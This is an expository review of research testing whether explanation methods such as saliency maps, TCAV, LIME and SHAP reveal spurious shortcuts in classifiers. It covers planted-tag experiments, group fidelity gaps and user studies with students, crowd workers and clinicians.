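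Two years later, some of the same researchers took up this difficulty in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in a single class: a small hospital tag, a striped pattern, or a blurred background. In the bone-age data, for example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

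A network doesn't always learn a planted signal, so the team tested whether each model had. They took untagged images that the model did not classify as pre-puberty and added the tag. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then classified as pre-puberty. They treated a model as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

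With both kinds of model in hand, they compared attribution maps in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares the flawed model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- The unknown-signal measure compares the flawed model's map of an untagged image with the normal model's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because a reviewer would see much the same picture whether or not the model had the flaw.
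- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of a tagged image. A high score is bad here too, because the normal model then looks as if it relies on the tag. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal tag-only map.

The comparisons use structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the tag. The ranges cover plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. The figure in brackets is for guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive signals while working back through the network.

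| Comparison | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.47–0.51 (0.76) | 0.71–0.79 (0.88) |
| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.32–0.35 (0.66) | 0.39–0.42 (0.64) |
| False alarm, flawed against normal | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.45–0.47 (0.69) | 0.59–0.68 (0.73) |
| False alarm, normal against ideal | 0.46–0.56 (0.61) | 0.41–0.48 (0.63) | 0.73–0.77 (0.81) |

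The top row supports the limited claim that an attribution map tends to highlight the tag when someone already suspects the tag and explains a tagged image. The bottom row weakens this claim, because the normal model's map highlights the tag nearly as much. On the dog photographs, the normal model's plain gradient map was closer to the ideal tag-only map (0.76) than the flawed model's was (0.71).

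Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal a signal the reviewer doesn't know about. I would not base this conclusion on the unknown-signal scores alone. Most are about 0.35, which is weak similarity on the team's own scale, so the flawed model's maps do look different from the normal model's. But the maps from two normal models trained from different random starting values might differ just as much, and the table doesn't include that comparison. A simpler reason to accept the conclusion is that an untagged image contains no tag to highlight, and an auditor usually has no normal model to compare with.

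The attribution methods failed on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. A heatmap can mark the whole background without showing that the blur is what matters.

The team also tested a concept-based method, TCAV. The user collects images that share a concept, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images. TCAV then measures how the score for a class changes along that direction. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it raised fewer false alarms than the attributions, but it did not detect the blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, they found no statistically significant difference between the flawed model and the normal one. That doesn't prove there was none, but a user who didn't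 think to test for a hospital tag would have had little evidence of the flaw.

Training-point ranking had a similar limitation, because the reviewer still had to choose a tagged test image to explain. For such an image, the flawed model's list of influential examples contained more tagged training images than the normal model's. The list could even reassure the reviewer, since the tagged training images all belonged to one class and so seemed to agree.

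### Do these measures work?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that similarity scores like these are very hard to interpret. For a toy task of telling hearts from ovals, they constructed perfect heatmaps, in which a flawed model's map highlights only a planted stripe, and heatmaps of pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the unknown-signal measure, the perfect maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so a useless method could get an excellent score on either measure.

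The similarity of 0.965 may depend on the toy images. In an earlier check by Adebayo and colleagues, two random images had a similarity below 0.00023. The result presumably depends on how strong the noise is and how the maps are scaled. Even so, a similarity score means little without knowing what a useless method would score on the same images.

Cardozo and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether explanations reveal a planted flaw. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed models and 100 normal ones. They then trained a separate classifier, the detector, to predict from a single explanation which kind of model produced it. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30. Random guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy near 0.5 means the detector learned nothing useful from the explanations.

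The detector did much better than that. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, its accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 on one set of simple computer-drawn shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on another. Across the two sets, its accuracy was 0.68 to 0.89 with training-point rankings and 0.57 to 0.74 with a concept-based method. Even when the planted signal was faint noise over the whole image, which is about as hard to point to as a blur, accuracy with the heatmaps was 0.72 and 0.99.

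On the second set of shapes, the flawed model could be identified from its heatmaps almost every time, even when the image had no planted signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person might use to identify it. They conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about a shortcut in a form that people can't perceive.

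I don't think this contradicts the earlier paper, because the detector had seen explanations from 70 models with exactly the flaw it was looking for. The signal was unknown only in that the test image might not contain it. An auditor with one suspicious model has no such collection, and would have to know the shortcut already to build one. The experiment does suggest that software might one day interpret explanations better than people can, if it could learn from a wide enough range of flaws to recognise a new one, but Cardozo and colleagues did not test that.

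### A more favourable result

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They planted three artefacts that resemble real ones: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting dark area at the bottom of the image. They added the artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images and to none of the negative ones.

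The test images had the artefact in the same proportion as the training images, so a held-out test would not reveal the problem. The AUC rose with the contamination and was almost 1 when every positive image had the artefact, so choosing a model by this score alone would have favoured the most contaminated one.

Sun and colleagues then measured how much of the artefact lay among the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions. They also compared the maps of the same image with and without the artefact, which should differ if the artefact changes the model's prediction. SHAP did best of the five post-hoc methods. It was extremely good at finding the tag but poor at finding the bright lines. Attri-Net, an interpretable model that draws a map for each disease and predicts from it, had the most balanced results. It was the only method to highlight the lines in a way people could understand. The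 gradient-based methods did poorly.

Sun and colleagues describe both SHAP and Attri-Net as reliable for checking an opaque model, and recommend SHAP to people who need to do this. Their advice seems to conflict with the results of Adebayo and colleagues, who found the methods they tested ineffective.

The choice of images explains much of this. Sun and colleagues scored the explanations only on images where adding the artefact changed the model's prediction. Each image therefore had a version containing the artefact, and the model was certainly using it. This matches the known-signal condition, in which Adebayo and colleagues also had some success. An auditor who doesn't know what the artefact is can't select X-rays this way.

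The methods differed too. Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient-based attributions, whereas the version of SHAP that did well covers whole patches of the image and measures how the score changes. SHAP probably found the small tag so easily because the tag fits inside one patch, unlike thin lines running down the image.

The choice of scoring test also affects which methods look good. Guided backpropagation had the best known-signal scores in the first experiment but did badly in the second. Sun and colleagues noticed that it highlighted the artefact about equally whether or not the model relied on the artefact. Such a method will do well if the test only checks whether the map highlights the tag in a flawed model, but badly if the test also includes a normal model. Its high false-alarm scores in the first experiment fit this explanation.

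A follow-up paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), describes a model that can produce a summary map for a whole disease as well as maps for individual patients. A reviewer could use the summary to spot a planted tag without first finding an X-ray that contains it. When the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of enlarged hearts, the text was legible in the summary map for that condition. It also appeared faintly in the map for fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies an enlarged heart. After they retrained the model with guidance about where to look, the text disappeared from the map. However, the method depends on the developer building an interpretable model from the start, and text in a fixed place is an easy case.

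### Do the maps show what the model learned?

A planted tag is usually bright and sharp-edged, so an attribution method that only highlighted conspicuous things would find it every time and would seem to have discovered the shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly in *Feature salience*.

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and the same number of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top of the picture, so the watermark helped to predict the answer. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it didn't help. The last version had no watermarks. Clark and colleagues trained networks on each version and tested them on all three, with these AUCs:

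| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data had clearly learned the shortcut. They had the highest score of all on data like their training data, but their score fell by 0.13 when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs. The balanced networks did equally well on every test set.

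If attribution maps reveal what a model has learned, they should put much more weight on the watermark in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones. Clark and colleagues measured this as

relative importance = (average importance of a watermark pixel) / (average importance of any pixel in the image)

A value of 1 means that the watermark gets no special attention. They ran five popular methods on every test image, once with the watermark and once without it: integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, deconvolution, and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer.

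Relative importance was around 2 for images with a watermark and around 1 for images without one, across all five methods and all three kinds of network. The watermark's presence accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation in relative importance (R²), depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data accounted for only 2 or 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network, produced similar maps.

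The 3% figure excludes the networks trained without watermarks. With those included, the type of training accounted for 8 to 31% of the variation, but the watermark's importance was highest in the networks trained without it, which is not what an auditor would want.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the numerical brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high values and light pixels low ones. The pictures were the same, and the networks learned them equally well. But the gradient version of SHAP and one form of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than before the watermark was added. Integrated gradients behaved the same way for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the other form of LRP still highlighted the watermark.

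This is not so surprising, at least for SHAP, because its attributions depend on the baseline, which here was zero for every pixel. Pixels with high values tend to get large attributions, while pixels near zero get hardly any. The programmer's arbitrary choice of which end of the scale stands for "white" changed what the map highlighted.

In another experiment, the team darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles in a set of 30,000 photographs, and the networks learned to use brightness. Their AUC was 0.97, but fell to 0.64 on data where brightness was unrelated to the answer. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned this shortcut. Deconvolution behaved as hoped, reacting to the changes in brightness only in networks that had learned the shortcut.

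These results undermine the common argument that a model relies on a feature because a saliency map highlights it. In the best-known success of saliency maps, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and the model was using the watermark as a shortcut. But the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not used it, so the highlighting was weak evidence of the shortcut.

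The figure of 3% may make the maps look less informative than they are, because it is a share of all the variation, including the large difference between images with and without a watermark. If relative importance were always 1 without a watermark, and with one were always 2.2 in the confounded networks and 1.8 in the balanced ones, a single watermarked image would be enough to tell which kind of network it was. Yet the type of training would account for less than 4% of the total variation. The real data are not like this, since Clark and colleagues report that the two distributions are hard to tell apart by eye for most methods.

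A map can also be faithful when it highlights the watermark in a network that has not learned the shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark did affect their scores. A balanced network may use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the picture underneath, as with the suppressor variables in the previous section. Clark and colleagues show that the maps do not separate shortcuts from other uses of a feature, but not that the maps misrepresent what the network computes.

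The experiment was also limited to one standard type of network and the default settings for each method. The researchers controlled the watermarks and the brightness but not the cats and dogs, which may have had even higher importance in some pictures. They did not test LIME or the patch-covering version of SHAP that Sun and colleagues recommend, so those methods may do better.

Clark and colleagues' accuracy table shows the value of testing a highlighted feature directly. The maps of the confounded and balanced networks looked alike, but only the confounded networks lost accuracy when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs.

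### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

All of these tests average over the people or pictures in the data. An explanation method could be faithful on average but unfaithful for a minority, which would make it particularly unhelpful for finding coverage gaps.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such differences in methods that explain an opaque classifier by training a simple model to imitate it. LIME does this near one case, and other methods do it for the whole dataset. The share of cases on which the imitation gives the same answer as the original is one measure of its fidelity. They compared fidelity between groups in four sets of real data:

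| What the classifier predicts | Number of people | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Sex |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | Race (five groups) |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | Sex |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | Race (two groups) |

In tests of two types of opaque classifier and four explanation methods, fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and was as much as 21% below the average for disadvantaged groups. Average fidelity can hide these differences, just as average error can hide a coverage gap.

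A difference in fidelity can also mislead someone who uses the imitation to check a classifier for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple relationship. Write the imitation's output as the classifier's output plus an error. Then, for groups 1 and 0,

gap in the imitation = gap in the classifier + (average error for group 1 − average error for group 0)

where the gap is the difference between the groups' average outputs. Suppose a bank's classifier approves 60% of men and 40% of women. If the imitation is right about men on average but approves 50% of women, an auditor who studies the imitation will find a gap of 10 points when the real one is 20. The errors matter only in so far as they differ between the groups. An imitation that was 10 points too generous to everybody would show the gap correctly.

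Giving more weight to neglected groups while training the imitation reduced the differences in fidelity in some settings but did not eliminate them. Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated people using explanations to make decisions, and found that larger differences may lead to less accurate decisions for some groups.

A difference in fidelity between groups does not show that the training data are unrepresentative, and equal fidelity does not show that the data are fine. In the blood-test example from the previous section, the explanations were equally faithful for both groups. Popoola and Sheppard add that even attributions of equal quality would not be enough for fairness, because some groups may be less able to understand an explanation or act on it.

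### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

In most of these experiments, the explanations worked best when someone already knew what to look for. Some recent methods try to avoid relying on this knowledge by searching many cases at once for patterns that behave like shortcuts.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from the model's mistakes. One of their tests uses Waterbirds, a collection in which 95% of the training pictures match the bird to its background, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. A model that relies on the background will tend to miss a waterbird photographed over land. It would get the answer right if there were water in the picture. The method turns this observation into a search:

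1. Cut the pictures that the model calls "waterbird" into patches, and record the network's internal activity for each patch.
2. Break this activity down into about ten recurring patterns, which serve as candidate concepts. The patterns can only add to one another and never cancel, which tends to make them easier to interpret.
3. For each picture the model gets wrong, nudge the internal activity in the direction that would correct the answer.
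4. Record which concepts the nudge switches on or off.

A shortcut should switch on when the nudge corrects a missed waterbird, and switch off when it corrects a landbird that the model took for a waterbird. Each concept's score is the average of these two rates, after subtracting from each the rate of the opposite switch. If the "water" concept switched on for 60% of the missed waterbirds and off for 70% of the misclassified landbirds, and never switched the opposite way, it would score 0.65. The bird's shape should score lower, because a missed waterbird already has the right shape.

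On Waterbirds, the concepts that scored above 0.55 mostly represented background. Suppressing the top-scoring concepts raised accuracy for the worst-affected group by up to 17.9 percentage points without retraining. The results were weaker on a collection of celebrity photographs, where the model had to recognise blond hair and the planned shortcut was gender. The correlation between the flagged concepts and gender averaged only 0.16, against 0.12 for the other concepts. Suppressing the flagged concepts still raised accuracy for the worst-affected group by up to 10.4 points, so they were evidently related to the errors. The method looks for recurring patches, so it may not be able to capture gender, which shows in many parts of a face at once.

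The method is a real advance on TCAV because nobody has to name or label the shortcut. It does require the correct class for each picture in the audit, and the model must make some mistakes for the search to use. If every waterbird in the audit were over water, a model that had learned only the background would make hardly any. The auditor must also look at the flagged patches and decide what they have in common. The researchers set the threshold of 0.55 using data where they knew the answer. In one test with an unbiased model, they report only that no concept scored above 0.7, so some could have scored between 0.55 and 0.7 and been false alarms.

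Some shortcuts are harder for this kind of search to find than others. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of ACE, an earlier method that cuts images into segments and groups the ones that look alike. ACE could find a hospital tag, because a tag forms its own segment, but not a blur.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, group attribution maps because a map averaged over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images or appears in different places. Their method compares three models: the one under audit, one that predicts a suspected attribute such as sex, and a reference model trained on data in which that attribute is roughly balanced. It divides each image into a grid and ranks the squares by attribution. If the audited model and the attribute model emphasise the same squares, even after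 allowing for what the reference model emphasises, the overlap counts as evidence of a shortcut. The method then sorts the images into groups with similar patterns.

Comparing with a reference model may partly protect against the problem Clark and colleagues found, since a conspicuous object should attract attention in all three models. Across five image collections, including chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions, the groups had different error rates. An auditor could therefore start with the groups most likely to contain mistakes.

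But the method requires someone to suspect the attribute first and have labels for it. It can show where in the image a model may be picking up a patient's sex, and in which patients. If the shortcut is the scanner type and nobody has thought of that, there is no scanner model to compare with.

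## Experiments on whether people notice the flaw

An explanation that clearly shows a shortcut helps only if someone notices the shortcut and recognises it as wrong. Some tests simulate the reader instead of checking whether real people do this. When Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME, for example, they marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that users would recognise all of them. They then ran three experiments with real people and got encouraging results.

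### Huskies, wolves and snow

For the best-known of these experiments, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

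The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They looked at ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right on eight but misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

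| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students mentioned the snow only after seeing the explanations, which is too many to attribute to chance. However, the experiment made the flaw easy to find. Nearly half of the students suspected the snow before seeing the explanations, probably because the classifier's two mistakes pointed to it. Five of the ten photographs contained snow, so the explanations could highlight it repeatedly, and anyone can recognise snow in a photograph of a dog. Ribeiro and colleagues also recruited students who knew what a spurious correlation is, and the first round of questions had already prompted them to think about how the classifier worked.

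No control group answered the questions twice without explanations. The lack of a sound classifier for comparison matters more. After seeing the explanations, 24 of the 27 students did not trust the bad classifier. If 20 of them would also have distrusted a good classifier, perhaps because any explanation made of odd patches looks suspicious, their distrust would be almost useless for distinguishing a bad classifier from a good one.

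Another experiment did include a better classifier, and its participants were not machine-learning experts. Ribeiro and colleagues reused the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism and trained a second classifier after removing many of the words that would not help elsewhere. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 pages from Christian and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone relying on the held-out test would have chosen the wrong classifier.

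Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw explanations of the two classifiers side by side for a handful of posts, with at most six words in each explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues found that when LIME supplied the explanations and a second program chose posts that covered the most important words, 89% of the workers picked the better classifier, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

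In the remaining experiment, workers looked only at the worse classifier and marked words that it should stop using. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The workers also tended to agree on which words to remove. They removed about 200 words, 174 of which were chosen by at least half of the workers.

These results are impressive for lay people, who might not have achieved them by looking at the data alone. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection of posts without noticing the problem. The explanations probably helped because they consisted of words, and a reader needs no expertise to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. But the workers who compared two classifiers could do so only because someone had already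 found and removed many of the bad words. The workers who marked words for removal had no second classifier, but their task implied that there was something to remove.

### Reviewers who do not know what to look for

In computational tests, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations did not reliably expose a flaw unless the reviewer already suspected it. An auditor usually has no hint of what to suspect. The researchers also asked 200 people to judge models with and without a planted flaw. The participants included 51 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and 52 people unfamiliar with the subject, and about half of all participants had trained a machine-learning model before.

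Participants said whether they would recommend using a model that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that there might be spurious signals. They compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition, in which participants saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median rating in each case.

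| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants without the warning did not conclusively reject the flawed models, whichever explanation they saw. Among participants with the warning, only those who saw concept scores conclusively rejected the models.

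Concept scores may have an advantage here because they come with names, so a reader who sees a high score beside "hospital tag" doesn't have to interpret a picture. But someone must have thought to include the tag as a concept beforehand.

The table could also mean that the warning made people stricter without making them any better at telling a flawed model from a normal one. Among participants who saw concept scores, the median ratings for the flawed and normal models were both one point lower with the warning, so the gap between them stayed at one point. The gap was also one point among those who saw heatmaps, with or without the warning, although their median never fell below 3. Medians on a five-point scale are too crude to settle this, since many people can change their ratings without moving the median.

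The warning did not help participants who saw only predictions. They gave the flawed model a higher median rating than the normal one, when it should have been lower. Training-point rankings got a 3 in every column, as if they contained no information about which model was flawed.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In medicine, the people who see a model's explanations are often busy treating a patient rather than deciding whether to adopt the model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect these clinicians from a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, with a median age of 34.

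Each clinician read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely three possible causes were: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They judged the first two cases without help, so that the researchers could measure their normal accuracy. The next six cases came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with heatmaps (226 people). The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

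One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output to the clinicians as a pneumonia prediction. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, so the bright areas fell on the bones instead of the lungs. In an interview in The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, Sarah Jabbour said the team had meant these explanations to be obviously wrong. They had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

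Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8). It changed as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

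When the model was biased, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2).

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. However, the interval includes gains as large as 7.2 points, which would make up more than half of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost. The team had hoped the heatmaps would lead clinicians to ignore the biased predictions. That would have returned accuracy to about 73%, a gain of about 11 points, which is well outside the interval.

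There is also little sign that the heatmaps helped clinicians tell the two models apart. The apparent gain from heatmaps was 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.3 with the biased one. Both gains are small, and if the heatmaps had worked as a warning, they should have made a much bigger difference when they highlighted the wrong part of the body.

The Hospitalist reports that accuracy fell mainly because specificity fell, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient didn't have. The heatmaps did little to prevent this. In one case the University of Michigan describes, the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

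Diagnostic accuracy doesn't show at which step the explanations failed. Some clinicians may not have looked closely at the heatmap, and others may not have known what the colours meant. Some may have found the bright collarbones odd but still let the prediction influence them because they had no better idea of what was wrong with the patient. Jabbour argues that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

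Each participant in the online survey saw at most three biased predictions, mixed with three from the standard model. Clinicians who used the biased model every day might eventually notice that it kept finding pneumonia in very old patients. But a real shortcut is unlikely to be as conspicuous as this one. If the model had estimated age from a patch of lung, a clinician would have had no reason to object to the heatmap.

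### Readers who can see the whole model

People may struggle to find a model's flaws even when they can read the model itself instead of a heatmap. In 2018, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a related experiment with a linear model that predicts house prices. Because the model is linear, its coefficients describe completely and accurately how it works. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary of the results, people found it hard to debug the model even when they could see its coefficients.

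This is a difficulty for Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models in place of explained ones. As in the blood-test example, someone can read a model and still not recognise its mistakes. Suppose a model adds £3,000 to the price for every square metre. A buyer can object only if they know roughly what a square metre is worth in that area. If the model has no information about the motorway next to a particular flat, every coefficient could look sensible and the price would still be too high.

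Understanding one decision doesn't necessarily help people predict the next one. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and others in which heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. That is a serious limitation for anyone who uses a few explained cases to judge how a model will treat thousands of other people.

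### Accurate information that hides the flaw

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether adding true but unhelpful information makes people more likely to overlook evidence of a flaw. They built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, using records of about 20,000 people who took it in the 1990s. The model predicted that Black men fail and everyone else passes. Because most candidates pass, it was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone passes would have been right 94.8% of the time.

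The researchers showed 83 people one of three versions of an explanation:

- The baseline version gave the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the fact that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the "AI system".
- A longer version added statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The fullest version also added charts of how the candidate compared with others, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

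Each person saw eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. People given the fullest explanation agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% in the other two groups, a difference of about one candidate in eight. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was wrong, and more satisfied with the explanation. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group. The group shown only the accuracy statistics averaged 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either.

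Extra information also seems to have made the discrimination harder to notice. In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 participants reported a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other two groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, the baseline group rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9, and each of the other groups rated it at 4.8. Differences in the ratings for gender bias, bias in general and ethics were not statistically significant. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

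Only three of the 83 participants, one in each group, partly identified the information the model relied on, for example by naming race and family income. None got it completely right, and some explicitly praised the model for having no racial or gender bias.

All the displayed information was accurate and included the candidates' race and gender, but the researchers deliberately left out the evidence that the model relied on those two features. They omitted feature-importance scores, which would have attributed the predictions entirely to race and gender. They also showed whether the three similar candidates had really passed, instead of what the model predicted for them. Only a fraction of Black men actually failed, so this concealed that the model predicted failure for every Black man.

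The experiment therefore tests the effect of extra information, not of a faithful attribution. A list in which race and gender had large scores and everything else had zero might have alarmed participants immediately, just as the Mechanical Turk workers noticed the bad religion classifier from its list of words. Correll and colleagues also wrote the discriminatory rule by hand, so participants had no unrepresentative training data to discover. But the results are a reason to be wary of the dashboards that often accompany a model. A company could truthfully describe its data, accuracy and similar cases but leave out what drives the predictions, and its customers could end up trusting a bad model more than if they had been given hardly any explanation.

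### Other studies with clinicians

The results of a few experiments might be unusually discouraging. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched for all studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image models, and found 51. In the final round of selection, they excluded 90 other papers because no health professional had helped evaluate the explanations.

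The poor result for heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment is broadly typical. Ud Din and colleagues report that feature attributions were more often associated with better opinions among clinicians, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Their effect on automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong, was also unclear. In several studies, concept-based explanations and explanations that show similar examples were associated with better opinions and better measured performance. This agrees with the better result for concept scores in Adebayo's experiment, but not with the failure of training-point rankings, which also show examples.

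Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence methodologically fragile, partly because some studies include so few participants. They rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. Jabbour's experiment, which randomly assigned 457 participants, is more informative about decisions than a small study of whether doctors like a heatmap.

The bigger difficulty is that the studies often don't test whether people notice the flaw. The outcomes in the review are understanding, trust, decisions, preference and whether clinicians can act on the explanation. More trust is a good result if the model works well, but harmful if it has learned a shortcut. A study that uses only a good model can't show whether clinicians would have trusted a bad one just as much.

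A system for setting insulin doses shows that an explanation can help clinicians without being much use for catching flaws. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately when they used the system with its explanations. Both junior and senior clinicians became more confident, but the senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed.

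The explanations came from a relative of Shapley values that also gives credit to pairs of features. A panel of three experts reviewed them repeatedly, and the team turned the panel's objections into constraints on the explanation. Roughly, the method chooses attributions that minimise

(error in matching the model) + (penalty for contradicting medical knowledge)

The penalty produced explanations that experts judged more correct. But if the dosing model had learned something medically senseless, the penalty would tend to keep it out of the explanation, where an auditor would want to see it. For instance, one of the constraints dealt with missing entries in the patient's record. A doctor may find it unhelpful to read that a missing test affected the dose, but which tests are missing can depend on the hospital's practices, and a model that relies on them may fail elsewhere. This is not a criticism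 of the experiment, since He and colleagues wanted to help clinicians choose doses, but it does make experts' approval poor evidence that an explanation would reveal a flaw.

### What training, warnings and the task change

No two of these experiments gave different groups the same task, so the fact that graduate students did much better than clinicians may have little to do with who took part. Lay people did very well when they compared lists of words and poorly when Correll and colleagues withheld the evidence of which features the model used. Clinicians know far more than graduate students or lay people about where pneumonia appears on an X-ray, but the biased model still misled them.

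Whether people notice the flaw probably depends a great deal on the task they are given. Ribeiro and colleagues asked their students how the classifier worked, whereas Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians what was wrong with a patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* similarly notes that engineers tend to want explanations of a model's inner workings, for purposes such as debugging, while clinicians care more about whether the output is clinically relevant. An engineer would see a heatmap that highlights the collarbones as a bug, but a clinician with a sick patient may simply treat it as irrelevant and move on to the blood tests. A hospital that wants to find shortcuts would probably do better to assign someone to look for them than to hope that doctors will spot them during a shift, although none of these experiments compared the two arrangements directly.

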